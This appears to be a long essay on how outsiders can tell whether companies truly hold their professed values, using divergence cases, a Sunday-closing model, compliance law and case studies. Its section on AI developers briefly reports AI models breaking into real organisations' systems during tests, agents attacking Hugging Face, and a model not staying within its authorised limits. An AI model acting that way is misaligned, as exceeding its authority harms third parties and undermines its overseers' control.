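Critics of corporate character generalize doubts like the one about companies that left Russia. They say that companies can easily fake their values, and that outsiders can't tell which companies are faking.

Diamantis discusses a company that keeps religious observances only because they attract religious customers. In a comparison he borrows from Amy Sepinwall, someone who never eats animal products may be vegan, keep kosher or do both, and nobody can tell which from her meals. People's motives are often unclear in this way. A woman may go to church every week because she believes, or because her neighbours think well of churchgoers. But her friends can usually form a reasonable opinion of her motives, and Diamantis thinks their methods also work for companies.

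The easiest method is to ask. A company can explain its reasons through its chief executive, official filings or press office. But a company that fakes a commitment for profit would lose the profit by saying so, just as a churchgoer who attends only for her neighbours' esteem would lose it by admitting why she goes. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that the commitment is real, though an admission would be strong evidence that it is fake.

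Her friends can also look at the rest of her life. If she joins every club that has influential members, she probably goes to church for the same reason. A company that professes a faith but overcharges its customers whenever it can probably cares more about money than the faith. This test works less well when the other conduct has little to do with the value. Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops known for its evangelical values, agreed in 2017 to give up 5,500 artefacts that smugglers had taken out of Iraq. Diamantis notes that the public seemed surprised, as if people expected a company with one virtue to have others. He thinks research might find some such connection, but a company could be careless about customs law and still sincerely keep the Sabbath.

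The clearest evidence comes from a divergence case, where the professed value and a rival motive would lead to different actions. Diamantis's example is a religious company that would make more money by opening on Sundays.

### Two firms that close on Sundays

Suppose two furniture chains, Alder and Birch, both say that they value a day of rest. Each of them closes on Sundays if

v + b − c > 0,

where v is the weight the firm gives to the day of rest, b is the custom it gains by closing, and c is the sales it loses, all in millions of dollars a year. Closing can bring in custom because devout shoppers may prefer a firm that respects the Sabbath. Alder gives the day of rest no weight, so its v is 0. Birch's v is 4. The table shows the total for each firm in three markets.

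| Custom gained (b) | Sales lost (c) | Alder (v = 0) | Birch (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1, so it closes | 5, so it closes |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.5, so it opens | 2.5, so it closes |
| 0.5 | 5 | −4.5, so it opens | −0.5, so it opens |

In a market with many devout shoppers, closing pays for itself and both firms close. An observer who saw only this market could not tell the firms apart, however long she watched. In a market with few devout shoppers, closing costs each firm a net 1.5 million. In this divergence case, Alder opens and Birch stays closed. When the net cost rises to 4.5 million, Birch opens too.

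A value can be real without outweighing everything else, so the last market does not show that Birch's value was fake. Birch would give up 1.5 million a year for the day of rest, but not 4.5 million. The two firms behave differently only when the net cost of closing, c − b, is at least 0 and less than 4. A useful test must therefore make closing expensive enough to deter a firm that lacks the value, but not so expensive that it also deters a firm that has it.

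Each observation also limits what v can be. Birch closes when closing has a net cost of 1.5 million and opens when that cost is 4.5 million, so its v is more than 1.5 and at most 4.5. Alder's decision to open in the second market shows only that its v is at most 1.5, so it might still care a little.

The test is harder to apply to real firms because they act on forecasts. If Alder's managers wrongly expected closing to bring in 3 million instead of 0.5 million, they would close, lose money and look devout. They might also be counting on a reputation that will pay off in ten years. So an investigator needs to know what the managers expected when they decided, and a forecast from that time is better evidence than the following year's accounts. Alder's later behavior is also useful evidence, because it would open once the accounts revealed the mistake.

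Hobby Lobby closes on Sundays, which its owners calculate costs them millions in sales every year, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc.* (2014), a case about the company's health insurance. That gives a figure for c, but without a figure for b, it does not prove that the company gives the Sabbath any weight of its own. However, the company also turns down profitable business that would promote alcohol, and it would be surprising if both policies happened to make money.

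### What penalties hide

Now suppose that a law forbids Sunday trading. The fine is 6 million a year, and a firm that opens has an even chance of having to pay it. The expected penalty, p, is therefore 3 million, and each firm closes if

v + b + p − c > 0.

In the second market, Alder's total rises from −1.5 to 1.5, so it now closes just as Birch does. With the law in place, their behavior no longer shows how they differ. ACME's filter raises the same problem as long as the inspector keeps visiting.

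But the penalty also makes Alder and Birch act differently in the third market. Alder's total there is −1.5 and Birch's is 2.5, so Alder opens and Birch closes. Without the law, both would have opened. Commitment can therefore still be detected when there are penalties, but an investigator has to look for situations in which breaking the law would be profitable even after allowing for the likely fine.

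Authorities can also reward good conduct, with much the same effect on the evidence. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), companies that report their own misconduct to the US Justice Department may now avoid charges or pay much smaller penalties. A post on LexBlog adds that the department wants the policy to encourage investment in compliance programmes, which are the training, checks and reporting lines meant to stop staff from breaking the law. The policy may be a sensible way to reduce crime, but when confessing reduces the penalty, a company that values honesty and a company that expects to be found out will both confess, and both may pay for an impressive compliance programme.

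### Looking inside the organisation

Sometimes an institution's stated values have never conflicted with its interests. Diamantis points out that companies with a religious affiliation often profit most by strengthening it. He cites the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A, which claims that its values attract people who want to be associated with the company. If acting on its religious values is always profitable, we can't tell from the company's record whether it would still do so at a loss.

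Diamantis compares such a company to salt that has never been wet. The salt is still soluble, and a chemist can tell this from its structure. An investigator can similarly work out from a company's decision structure whether it would choose profit or piety if the two conflicted. Financial regulators already do something similar with stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a stock market crash or high unemployment. Diamantis thinks companies are easier to study this way than people, because investigators can examine a company's internal structure.

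At Alder and Birch, an investigator would want to know who can change the opening hours and what those people are paid for. If Alder's regional managers set their own hours and receive bonuses based on weekly sales, they will probably open on Sundays as soon as closing stops being profitable. If Birch needs the consent of trustees who gain nothing from higher sales, it will probably stay closed on Sundays for longer. Hobby Lobby has some features like Birch's. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the Green family runs the company through a trust that the family intends to govern by religious principles, and each family member has signed a pledge to run the business by the family's faith. The pledge is partly just another statement of values, but the trust determines who can decide.

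This kind of inspection is less reliable than the comparison with salt suggests. Chemists can infer that dry salt would dissolve because they have seen similar salt dissolve many times. No two companies are that similar, and no known law connects each arrangement of posts and bonuses to what a company will do. The official structure may also differ from the one people follow. An investigator can partly make up for this by looking at smaller conflicts, for example by checking whether Birch's managers ever asked to open on a single Sunday before Christmas and what the trustees told them.

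Inspection may also show that a trait depends on one person. Diamantis accepts that a single vocal employee can foster a culture of harassment, and that managers strongly influence the ethics of the people below them. If Birch stays closed only because its chairman insists, one can predict its behavior next year but not after he retires.

### The child who works only while watched

John Hasnas gave Diamantis the example of a child who does her homework carefully and on time every day while a parent watches. She may be industrious, or just obedient or afraid. If she leaves for college and prefers video games to studying, the discipline clearly came from her parent. A company that obeys the law because it fears a fine may be like this child.

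Diamantis replies that divergence cases and structural inspection can separate these motives too. But he also thinks the comparison between the law and a parent fails. A parent counts as an external influence because the parent can leave the room, but the law creates corporations and gives them their powers, so removing it would destroy the company. Judging a company's dispositions by what it would do without the law is therefore like denying that a child is disposed to breathe because she would not breathe in outer space. He concludes that a company that obeys the law because of legal penalties is still law-abiding.

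This reply conflates two things the law does. ACME needs the law that allows it to own a factory and sign contracts, as a child needs air, but it would still exist if a legislature repealed the fine for polluting the river or cut the inspector's budget. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Hobby Lobby* gives examples of companies acting without this kind of pressure, like a child whose parent has left the room. A company may control its pollution more strictly than the law requires, or give its workers abroad better conditions than local law demands.

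Diamantis is right that nobody can be law-abiding where there is no law. But even this trait can be tested, because some laws are rarely enforced, and a company that respects the law for its own sake will obey those too. A company can also be law-abiding without caring about what the law protects. ACME might keep its discharge exactly at the legal limit and increase it whenever the limit rises.

His reply does contain a useful warning that if commitment required good conduct in the absence of all pressure, nobody could ever demonstrate it. Nobody has observed a company free from every sanction, or a person, since people grow up among parents, neighbours and police. It is more reasonable to ask what happens when one sanction weakens. The title of Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* suggests that American companies now face weaker enforcement.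 A company that keeps its compliance programme at full strength while prosecutors are less active gives some evidence of commitment, though its lawyers may just expect enforcement to return.

### Whether internal rules are constraints or commitments

A company's own rules are harder to classify than the law. Suppose that under Birch's charter, no shop may open on a Sunday and any manager who opens one will lose her job. Half of the managers would like to open. The rule might constrain Birch, or it might constitute Birch's commitment to a day of rest.

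One reason to call the charter a constraint is that the managers obey it much as the child obeys her parent. If the rule lapsed on a Friday, half the shops would be open that Sunday. A man who knows that he drinks too much may give a friend the key to his drinks cabinet. He stays sober, but we would not call him moderate, because the lock is what keeps him from drinking. Birch's charter seems to work in the same way. It also matters where a rule comes from. If Birch adopted its rule only because a landlord insisted, the pressure is still external. The same is true if a company sets up a compliance department only because prosecutors go easier on companies that have one, even though the company's own staff now do the inspecting.

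But it is unclear what Birch could want apart from its rules and procedures. The drinker has a craving whether or not he locks the cabinet, so we can ask what he would do without the lock. Birch has no cravings. On Peter French's account, the managers' wish to open is only an input to Birch's decision, not Birch's own wish. Diamantis argues that we cannot take the law away from a corporation. That argument works better for Birch's rules and procedures than for the law, because without any decision structure Birch would just be a group of people with furniture to sell.

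The objection underrates even the drinker, who handed over the key because he cares about staying sober. If he does this every evening and tells his friend to ignore him when he begs for it back, it would be odd to say that sobriety means nothing to him, even though he lacks the virtue of moderation. Birch might likewise value a day of rest without having any admirable virtue.

But this argument is too broad if it counts every internal rule as a commitment. Birch needs some decision structure to exist, but it doesn't need this particular rule, so we can ask how the rest of the organisation treats it. Suppose customers begin to order furniture online, but the charter mentions only shops. Birch's directors might extend the rule to the warehouse and deliver a day later, or they might hire a contractor to pack orders on Sundays. If they keep extending and repairing the rule even when this hurts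 the business, and nobody outside insists on it, the rule is part of a wider disposition to protect the day of rest. If they keep looking for gaps in it, the rule is holding back a firm that is otherwise inclined to open.

On this view, the same rule can constrain a manager and be part of her employer's commitment. She may close her shop only to keep her salary, but that need not be the company's reason for closing it. Similarly, ACME's manager approved a production line to please her boss, but that was not ACME's reason for the decision. Some philosophers would still want more from Birch than well-maintained rules, such as goodwill towards the people who get the day off.

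The hardest case is a rule that nobody can change. If the founder had made the charter permanent and left no gaps in it, Birch would stay closed whatever happened, and its directors could never repair or evade the rule. One side would call this the firmest commitment a company could have, while the other would call it a dead man's control over people who no longer share his beliefs. There may be no further fact about Birch that could settle the matter, but the living directors deserve no credit for keeping a rule they could not have broken.

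### Sincere belief in court

Courts and prosecutors have to draw a line between commitment and compliance, and where they draw it depends on the area of law. *Hobby Lobby* concerned a federal rule that required employers' health plans to cover contraceptives. The Greens, who owned the company, objected to four of the twenty approved methods, which they believed could end a human life after conception. They relied on a statute that protects a person's exercise of religion. The government argued that a for-profit corporation could not exercise religion, but the company won.

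The U.S. Supreme Court held that a belief must be sincere to qualify for protection, and that a company's claim would fail if it used religion as a pretext to obtain an exemption for financial reasons. This is the distinction between Birch and Alder. The Court did not have to apply it, because nobody disputed that the Greens were sincere. It also did not attribute to the company a faith separate from theirs. It described corporate personhood as a legal fiction meant to protect human beings, and said that corporations can do nothing "separate and apart from" the people who own, run and work for them.

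The Court came closest to French's view when it considered owners who disagree. If some want to open on the Sabbath to make more money and others want to close, the Court said, judges will turn to state law and the company's governing structure to resolve the dispute. So even if only people have beliefs, the structure determines which owners' beliefs count.

The case could have tested Hobby Lobby's commitment. If the company had left the four contraceptives out of its plan, it would have owed about $475 million a year. Dropping health insurance would have cost roughly $26 million in penalties, though some supporters of the government suggested that this might save the company money. The Court doubted that, and added that the owners had religious reasons for insuring their staff. Since Hobby Lobby won, it never had to show which of these sums it would pay. The Greens' willingness to go to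 court is good evidence that their beliefs are sincere, but weak evidence of how much weight those beliefs have.

A large company with thousands of unrelated shareholders would be a harder case. The Court thought it improbable that such shareholders would agree to run a business on the same religious beliefs, and left the question open. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg repeated an earlier remark that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings". Diamantis thinks a test based on conduct would cover these companies. He would count a company as sincerely religious if it is disposed to do things like support religious projects, close on holy days and object when officials ask it to act against its faith. Judges could examine such conduct, but without divergence cases they still couldn't tell whether the company was sincere, since Alder also closes on holy days when that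 is profitable.

Consumers face a similar problem when a company advertises a value it lacks. Diamantis says that courts have no doctrine for telling a false claim about a company's commitments from "puffery", or exaggeration that nobody can sue over. He suggests asking whether the claim would lead a reasonable customer to expect some definite behaviour. Green packaging would not, but the GoodWeave label would, because it signifies that a business takes steps to avoid suppliers who use child labour. Under this proposal, courts could hold companies to specific promises but not to most corporate values statements, which are too vague to be false.

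Australia's Criminal Code Act 1995 looks at the organisation more directly. Prosecutors can prove that a company had the state of mind required for a crime by showing that its corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. The Act counts attitudes, rules and practices as parts of a culture, so a written policy does not protect a company whose staff routinely ignore it. A court can also consider whether the employee who committed the offence had good reason to expect a senior manager to permit it. This is a kind of structural inspection, since the court asks what the company would have done if someone had raised the matter.

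### Programmes that exist only on paper

American prosecutors ask about culture mainly when they decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether a compliance programme is well designed and whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith", in other words, whether it gives the programme enough resources and power to work. The remaining question, according to JD Supra's summary of an earlier edition, is whether the programme works in practice. Mondaq reports that prosecutors still used the 2024 edition in their assessments as of 2026.

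According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the 2017 edition called for prosecutors to look beyond written policies and find out whether a company had only a "paper program". Such a program is an example of Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, with criminal charges at stake. ACME's environmental policy might pass the question about design, since an expert could have written it, but it would fail the one about resources if the environmental officer had no budget and could not stop a production line.

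In the 2020 edition, the U.S. Department of Justice also quoted its manual's question about whether managers are enforcing the programme or tacitly encouraging misconduct. Prosecutors thus count internal enforcement in a company's favour. They do not say that a bank's staff were honest only because the bank would otherwise have fired them. In practice, this comes close to the view that a company's rules are part of its commitment, although prosecutors take this approach for the simpler reason that they want companies to prevent crime.

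The U.S. Department of Justice says prosecutors consider how good a company's compliance programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is when they decide whether to bring charges. The programme's quality at the time of the offence is better evidence of commitment, because a company already under investigation has an obvious reason to improve. Mondaq reports that Marnee Rand of the Justice Department told a conference in March 2026 that companies should start improving as soon as they understand what went wrong, rather than wait for settlement talks. Starting promptly is somewhat better evidence of commitment than starting late, but the company faces the threat of prosecution in both cases.

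### Compliance as a game

The legal scholar William Laufer doubts that any of this separates sincere companies from the rest. Diamantis quotes him describing a "compliance game" between companies, prosecutors and regulators. In Laufer's account, the authorities spare the largest firms because prosecuting them might endanger the economy, offer plea agreements to others, and occasionally prosecute a famous defendant to reassure the public. Small firms with little access to lawyers are by far the most likely to be convicted. Companies spend as much on compliance as will best reduce their legal risk, and everyone gains the appearance of integrity without worrying about whether crime falls.

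In terms of the Sunday example, a company that plays this game increases its spending on compliance until another dollar would reduce its expected penalty by less than a dollar. It could give no weight to obeying the law for its own sake. It might still do well on the questions about design and resources, because a programme that failed them would not reduce its penalty. Only the question about results could expose it, and Diamantis agrees that there is little data on whether the usual compliance tools work, though he finds it hard to believe that well-designed ones have no effect. Laufer makes sweeping claims about everyone's motives, but his argument doesn't depend on all of them. If the authorities rarely measure results, they cannot tell a company that has reformed from one that has only hired good consultants.

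Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, extend the criticism to the idea of corporate agency. They claim that people misuse the idea, not that it is implausible. Some philosophers, they argue, start out wanting to hold companies responsible and then look for a theory that permits it. They add that American criminal law treats corporations as persons only when this is convenient, and that prosecutors care less about how culpable a company was than about how it behaves after the offence. If they are right, a decision not to charge a company is poor evidence that it has good values. The existence of corporate criminal law also does little to show that companies can have values at all.

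Diamantis draws a different lesson. By the time a company is negotiating with prosecutors, it has usually all but admitted that it broke the law and that its compliance programme was inadequate, so it can only claim that it has changed. Diamantis recalls Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, usually over a long time. If companies are similar, a newly discovered offender cannot credibly claim to be committed to compliance, however sincere its directors feel. He proposes that courts put such companies on closely supervised probation, so that compulsory good conduct can gradually become a habit. He accepts that this would burden the courts, and another scholar, Miriam Baer, has warned that it invites judges to meddle in a company's daily affairs.

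American policy is moving the other way. Debevoise reports that under rules announced in March 2026, companies that report themselves and cooperate fully will not have to accept an outside monitor. Probation would also raise the same problem as watching a child. A company that had reformed and one that only feared punishment would behave alike under supervision, so the court could tell them apart only by ending the supervision and continuing to observe the company.

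## What organisations did when their stated values became costly

Hobby Lobby won its case, so nobody found out how much it would have paid to keep its beliefs. Other organisations have had to choose publicly between a value they professed and money, political favour or a lead over their rivals. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a general reason to expect organisations to give up the value.

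In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre starts from practices, which are complex cooperative activities such as medicine or chess. Each practice has internal goods, such as skill in making difficult diagnoses, which people can achieve only by taking part in it. Money, status and power are external goods, which people can also get in other ways, and the more one person has, the less there is for others.

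Medicine needs institutions such as hospitals, which have to acquire money and power and distribute them as rewards to sustain both themselves and the medicine practised there. Their managers therefore compete for patients, grants and staff, and may come to treat healing as a way of winning that competition. MacIntyre wrote that without virtues such as justice and courage, practices like medicine could not resist "the corrupting power of institutions".

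MacIntyre's readers disagree about how strong this claim is. On the stronger reading, institutions always corrupt, so a virtuous institution is a contradiction in terms. Geoff Moore and Ron Beadle read him more mildly. Because MacIntyre also insists that external goods such as money and power really are good, they take him to mean that an institution goes wrong only when its managers pursue these goods for their own sake or to excess. The milder reading is more plausible, because the stronger one cannot explain why some hospitals are so much better than others. Even the milder reading implies that an institution's values are always under some pressure, and that founders who want to protect them should give someone other than the managers the power to do so.

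### Salesforce and Costco

In 2020, after widely publicised police violence against Black people, many American companies promised to act against racism. Salesforce, a business software company that named equality as one of its four core values, made unusually specific commitments in *Our Next Actions on Racial Equality and Justice*. It promised that by the end of 2023 it would double the representation of Black employees among its American leaders and increase their representation in its whole American workforce by half. It also promised to spend $100 million with Black-owned businesses over three years and give $200 million over five years to organisations working for racial equality.

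Rozeboom's *Corporate Moral Credit* uses these pledges to contrast two readings of a company's motives. Taken at face value, the pledges came from a sense of justice. A cynic would suspect that Salesforce was protecting itself from public criticism and unhappy employees. Either motive would have led to the same promises in 2020. Rozeboom does not require a company to be indifferent to profit before it deserves credit, so both readings could be partly right.

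Salesforce then did much of what it had promised. In its equality update for 2023, it reported that it had doubled Black representation among its leaders, spent more than $250 million with Black-owned businesses and donated more than $181 million. It admitted missing its goals of raising the representation of underrepresented minorities by 50 per cent, both overall and in leadership, and said that hiring had changed as companies turned from rapid growth to profit. These are the company's own figures, and the $250 million bought goods and services that it presumably needed. But a company that wanted only a good headline in 2020 had little reason to spend more than twice what it had pledged.

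The pressure reversed in January 2025, when President Donald Trump, the day after he returned to the White House, ordered federal agencies to investigate diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes at large companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Costco defied Trump's DEI directive as Target and Walmart scaled back*. In March, Salesforce abandoned its diversity hiring goals. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce to End Diversity Hiring Targets After Trump Order* (2025) adds that the company's annual filing no longer called diversity and inclusion a core value, and no longer tied some executives' pay to measures of employee diversity. A spokesperson said that although Salesforce was not specifying representation goals, "we remain committed to our core value of equality".

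Two explanations fit what Salesforce did. It may have made its pledges to please whoever was powerful, then dropped them once powerful people disapproved. Or its lawyers may have been worried, so it dropped what was easiest to challenge, such as numerical goals and the bonuses tied to them, and kept the rest. As The Edge Singapore notes, Salesforce is one of the largest sellers of software to the American government, so it had a lot to lose.

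A third possibility is that Salesforce valued diversity, but not enough to risk this much for it. In that case, we would expect it to have tried to protect as much of its original aim as the law allowed, and there is some evidence that it did. Salesforce has checked for unequal pay for equal work for years, and in 2024 it adjusted the pay of 3 per cent of its employees. It still promises equal pay, equal opportunities and the dignity of every person in its *Stakeholder Impact Report*, and still lists equality among its core values in its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*.

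But Salesforce now uses "equality" to mean less. In 2020, it included changing who held senior jobs. Capacity's *Salesforce scales back diversity efforts* reports that the filing's section on "Equality, Diversity and Inclusion" became a section on "Equality", which focused on complying with equal-pay and anti-discrimination laws. A company that keeps a word but narrows its meaning can claim, without quite lying, that it has given nothing up. Who Salesforce hired and promoted after March 2025 would be better evidence of its values than what it called the policy.

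Costco, a chain of warehouse shops, kept its diversity programme. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative activist group, asked shareholders to vote for a report on the programme's legal and financial risks. Costco's board unanimously opposed the proposal, arguing that the programme helped the company attract and keep employees, please its customers and find more original merchandise. The board added that Costco made these efforts not "only for the sake of improved financial performance" but also for the well-being of the people whose lives it influenced.

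Shareholders voted on the proposal on 23 January 2025, two days after Trump's order. CBS News reported that more than 98 per cent of shares were voted against it, and PRI's *Report on Risks of Maintaining DEI Efforts at COSTCO WHOLESALE CORPORATION* records only 1.70 per cent in favour. But the board had written its reply before Trump took office, so Costco's conduct over the following year is a better test. In February 2026, Lichtenberg found that Costco still had its diversity office and programme, while Target and Walmart had cut theirs back. Manifest's *Costco No Action Anti-ESG SEC* reports that Costco also let shareholders vote on another proposal from the same group in 2026, although regulators had given companies wide freedom to exclude such proposals.

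Costco's decision to keep its diversity programme is not strong evidence of commitment, because it did not clearly cost the company anything. Costco risked an investigation, but its revenue grew by 8.2 per cent in the last quarter that Lichtenberg discusses. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst, gave him a purely commercial explanation: "Why rock the boat?" Most of the board's own reasons were commercial too. Because Costco sells mainly to households and small businesses, it had less to fear from an angry government than Salesforce did. The two companies could have given diversity the same weight and still acted differently, just as Birch closed on Sundays in one market and opened in another.

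Some of the evidence on Costco points the other way. The activists claimed that it had quietly renamed its programme "People and Communities" before the vote, and Lichtenberg notes that its management is still predominantly white, which the company acknowledges. If the activists were right about the name, comparing only the two companies' vocabulary would be misleading, because Costco kept its programme under a new name and Salesforce dropped its goals without changing the label.

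### Johnson & Johnson's recall and its talc

Johnson & Johnson's Credo, a statement of values from 1943, puts the people who use its products first and its shareholders last. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, the company's best-known painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million, then brought Tylenol back in packaging that would show if it had been tampered with. The company credited the Credo for its response, and business schools have taught the case ever since.

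The recall also made commercial sense, since few people would have kept buying capsules that might contain cyanide. Tylenol regained most of its market within about a year. But its managers could not count on this recovery when they decided, and some advertising experts thought the brand was finished.

The talc case is much less flattering to Johnson & Johnson. In December 2018, Reuters reported that between 1971 and the early 2000s, the company's talc had sometimes tested positive for small amounts of asbestos, which causes cancer, and that the company had not told regulators or the public. Most of the tests Reuters reviewed found no asbestos. Johnson & Johnson called the report false and says its talc is safe and free of asbestos. When it stopped selling talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada in 2020, it blamed falling demand and misinformation.

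A company that put its customers first would have warned them in both cases, unless it sincerely believed that the positive tests were errors. Concern for reputation would explain both why the company recalled the capsules, since everyone already knew about the deaths, and why it kept quiet about the talc, since a warning would have created suspicion. This explanation needs fewer assumptions, though it does not rule out an honest mistake.

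The recall came in the middle of the period that Reuters investigated, so the dates do not fit a gradual loss of principles. If the report is accurate, Johnson & Johnson may have had a narrower trait than the Credo describes. It acted generously in a public emergency caused by an outsider, but defensively when its own product was in doubt.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign for social causes. When they sold it to Unilever, a large consumer goods company, in 2000, they arranged for people other than its managers to protect its values. According to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*, they obtained a promise that the company would keep an independent board to lead its social mission, whoever owned it. The trustees who keep Birch closed on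 Sundays have a similar role.

The arrangement survived for two decades. Then, in 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and some American investors objected. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), the company and its independent directors later accused Unilever of censoring protests against the war in Gaza, suppressing planned criticism of Trump, and removing a chief executive who supported the activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

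In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), Magnum introduced a new code of conduct and term limits that counted years already served, and six of the eight directors left Ben & Jerry's board. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gives the company's money to other non-profits, also lost its funding. Its president, Liz Bankowski, told Marrow, in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, that the dispute was about whether a corporation could withhold money when earlier commitments and values became "inconvenient".

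Magnum describes the changes as ordinary good governance that the merger agreement allows, and says it is committed to funding the foundation. In court, it accuses the board's former chair, Anuradha Mittal, of abusive behaviour, of appointing friends as directors and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a non-profit she founded. Her lawyers say Magnum is trying to intimidate her because she supports Palestinian rights. Both sides' claims are allegations, but if Magnum's were true, they would matter for any such arrangement, because people who guard a company's values can have interests of their own.

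The agreement gave the guardians little power to defend themselves. In August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims against Unilever and part of an eighth. He ruled that the agreement did not entitle the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules, and the claims about missed payments could proceed.

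Within a week, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. The directors have experience in fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to Mirza (2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had added them improperly, and that the question was whether the brand would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". A spokesperson replied that the company's leaders remained committed to its progressive values.

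Cohen's question is a good test. If Magnum wanted only better governance, the new board should sometimes take positions that embarrass Magnum or lose it customers. If Magnum wanted the reputation for activism without the trouble, Ben & Jerry's will keep campaigning, but only for causes its customers already like. Continued activism is therefore not enough to settle the matter, and two public statements about the brand's values are also compatible with either explanation. The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026) reports Magnum's claim that the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice". Ben & Jerry's marketing chief, Jay Curley, told Creative Bloq's *How Ben & Jerry's became a beacon of brand bravery* that the company's values are the starting point for choosing causes, and that most of its staff work there because of those values.

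The case also makes it harder to say whose value was at stake. The independent board gave the social mission great weight, but the owner, who controlled the money, apparently gave it less. On French's account, both belong to the structure that turns people's views into the company's decisions. Perhaps Ben & Jerry's valued activism as long as the board and the owner rarely conflicted, and after 2021 there was no single answer to what it valued.

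Two decades of activism under a multinational owner are evidence against the claim that institutions always corrupt. What happened after 2021 suggests that a board can protect a value only as far as its legal powers allow. The directors would have been safer if they had controlled the foundation's income, been able to sue for the company and not been subject to the owner's eligibility rules. But all these protections together would also make a board very hard to remove if it misbehaved.

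The founders of Ben & Jerry's are now exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale and that separation would reduce investment in the social mission. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December 2026 (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Employee ownership might put people who share the mission in charge, but if a campaign led to a boycott, the employees would lose money on their shares and might lose their jobs.

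### Two AI developers under competition

Companies that develop advanced AI compete hard for customers, investors and researchers, and several have promised to put safety first. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

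This is a very clear example of what MacIntyre described, since a commitment to safety now depends on the company's position in a race. But the exception also has a defence that fits the milder reading of his theory. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, it may lose its influence without making anyone safer, so it might give up the pledge for the sake of the value behind it. A company that cared only about winning could make the same argument. The two explanations differ on what Anthropic would do with a comfortable lead and whether it accepts sacrifices that do not threaten its position. In August 2026, it said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. That counts in its favour, although it did so only after its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests.

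OpenAI, by contrast, may have put safety ahead of a costly delay in September 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Commitment to safety would explain the decision, but so would fear of another scandal. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a United States senator had since opened an investigation. If the model had exceeded its authority while customers were using it, that could have cost the company more than a delay.

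OpenAI had also begun to release the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, two days after classifying it at the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own safety framework. It restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers, so the release could be a responsible compromise or a sign that commercial pressure usually wins. Anthropic changed a general rule, while OpenAI delayed a single model, and each company has also done things that suggest the opposite about its values. It would therefore be unfair to treat these decisions as proof that Anthropic is insincere and OpenAI virtuous.

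### How much a few cases can prove

These companies are all famous, and each made news because its values conflicted with something else. Reporters don't cover a firm that quietly turns down a profitable contract every year, or one whose values have never been tested. The studies of corporate websites covered hundreds of companies but did not observe how they acted when their values were in conflict with something else. So neither kind of evidence shows how many companies hold the values they profess.

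A handful of cases can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 companies profess a value but only 600 hold it. Under heavy pressure, 30 per cent of those 600 give way, as do 90 per cent of the other 400.

| | Give way | Hold out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hold the value | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Only profess it | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

If newspapers report mainly on companies that give way, readers will see many apparent hypocrites and conclude that corporate values are fake, even though most companies in this example are sincere. Even among the 540 that give way, a third really held the value. Holding out is better evidence, since 420 of the 460 companies that hold out are sincere, but this depends on the pressure being heavy. If holding out cost almost nothing, as it may have for Costco, many more of the insincere companies would hold out too.

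A company that really held a value can abandon it in several ways. Keeping it may require too great a sacrifice, as it did for Birch in the third market. The company may change its mind, just as a person can lose a faith she once sincerely held. New owners may replace the people and rules that kept the value in place, as Cohen fears at Ben & Jerry's. Or the company may decide that a particular pledge no longer serves the value. That is the most charitable reading of Anthropic's decision, though it is also the easiest excuse to invent.

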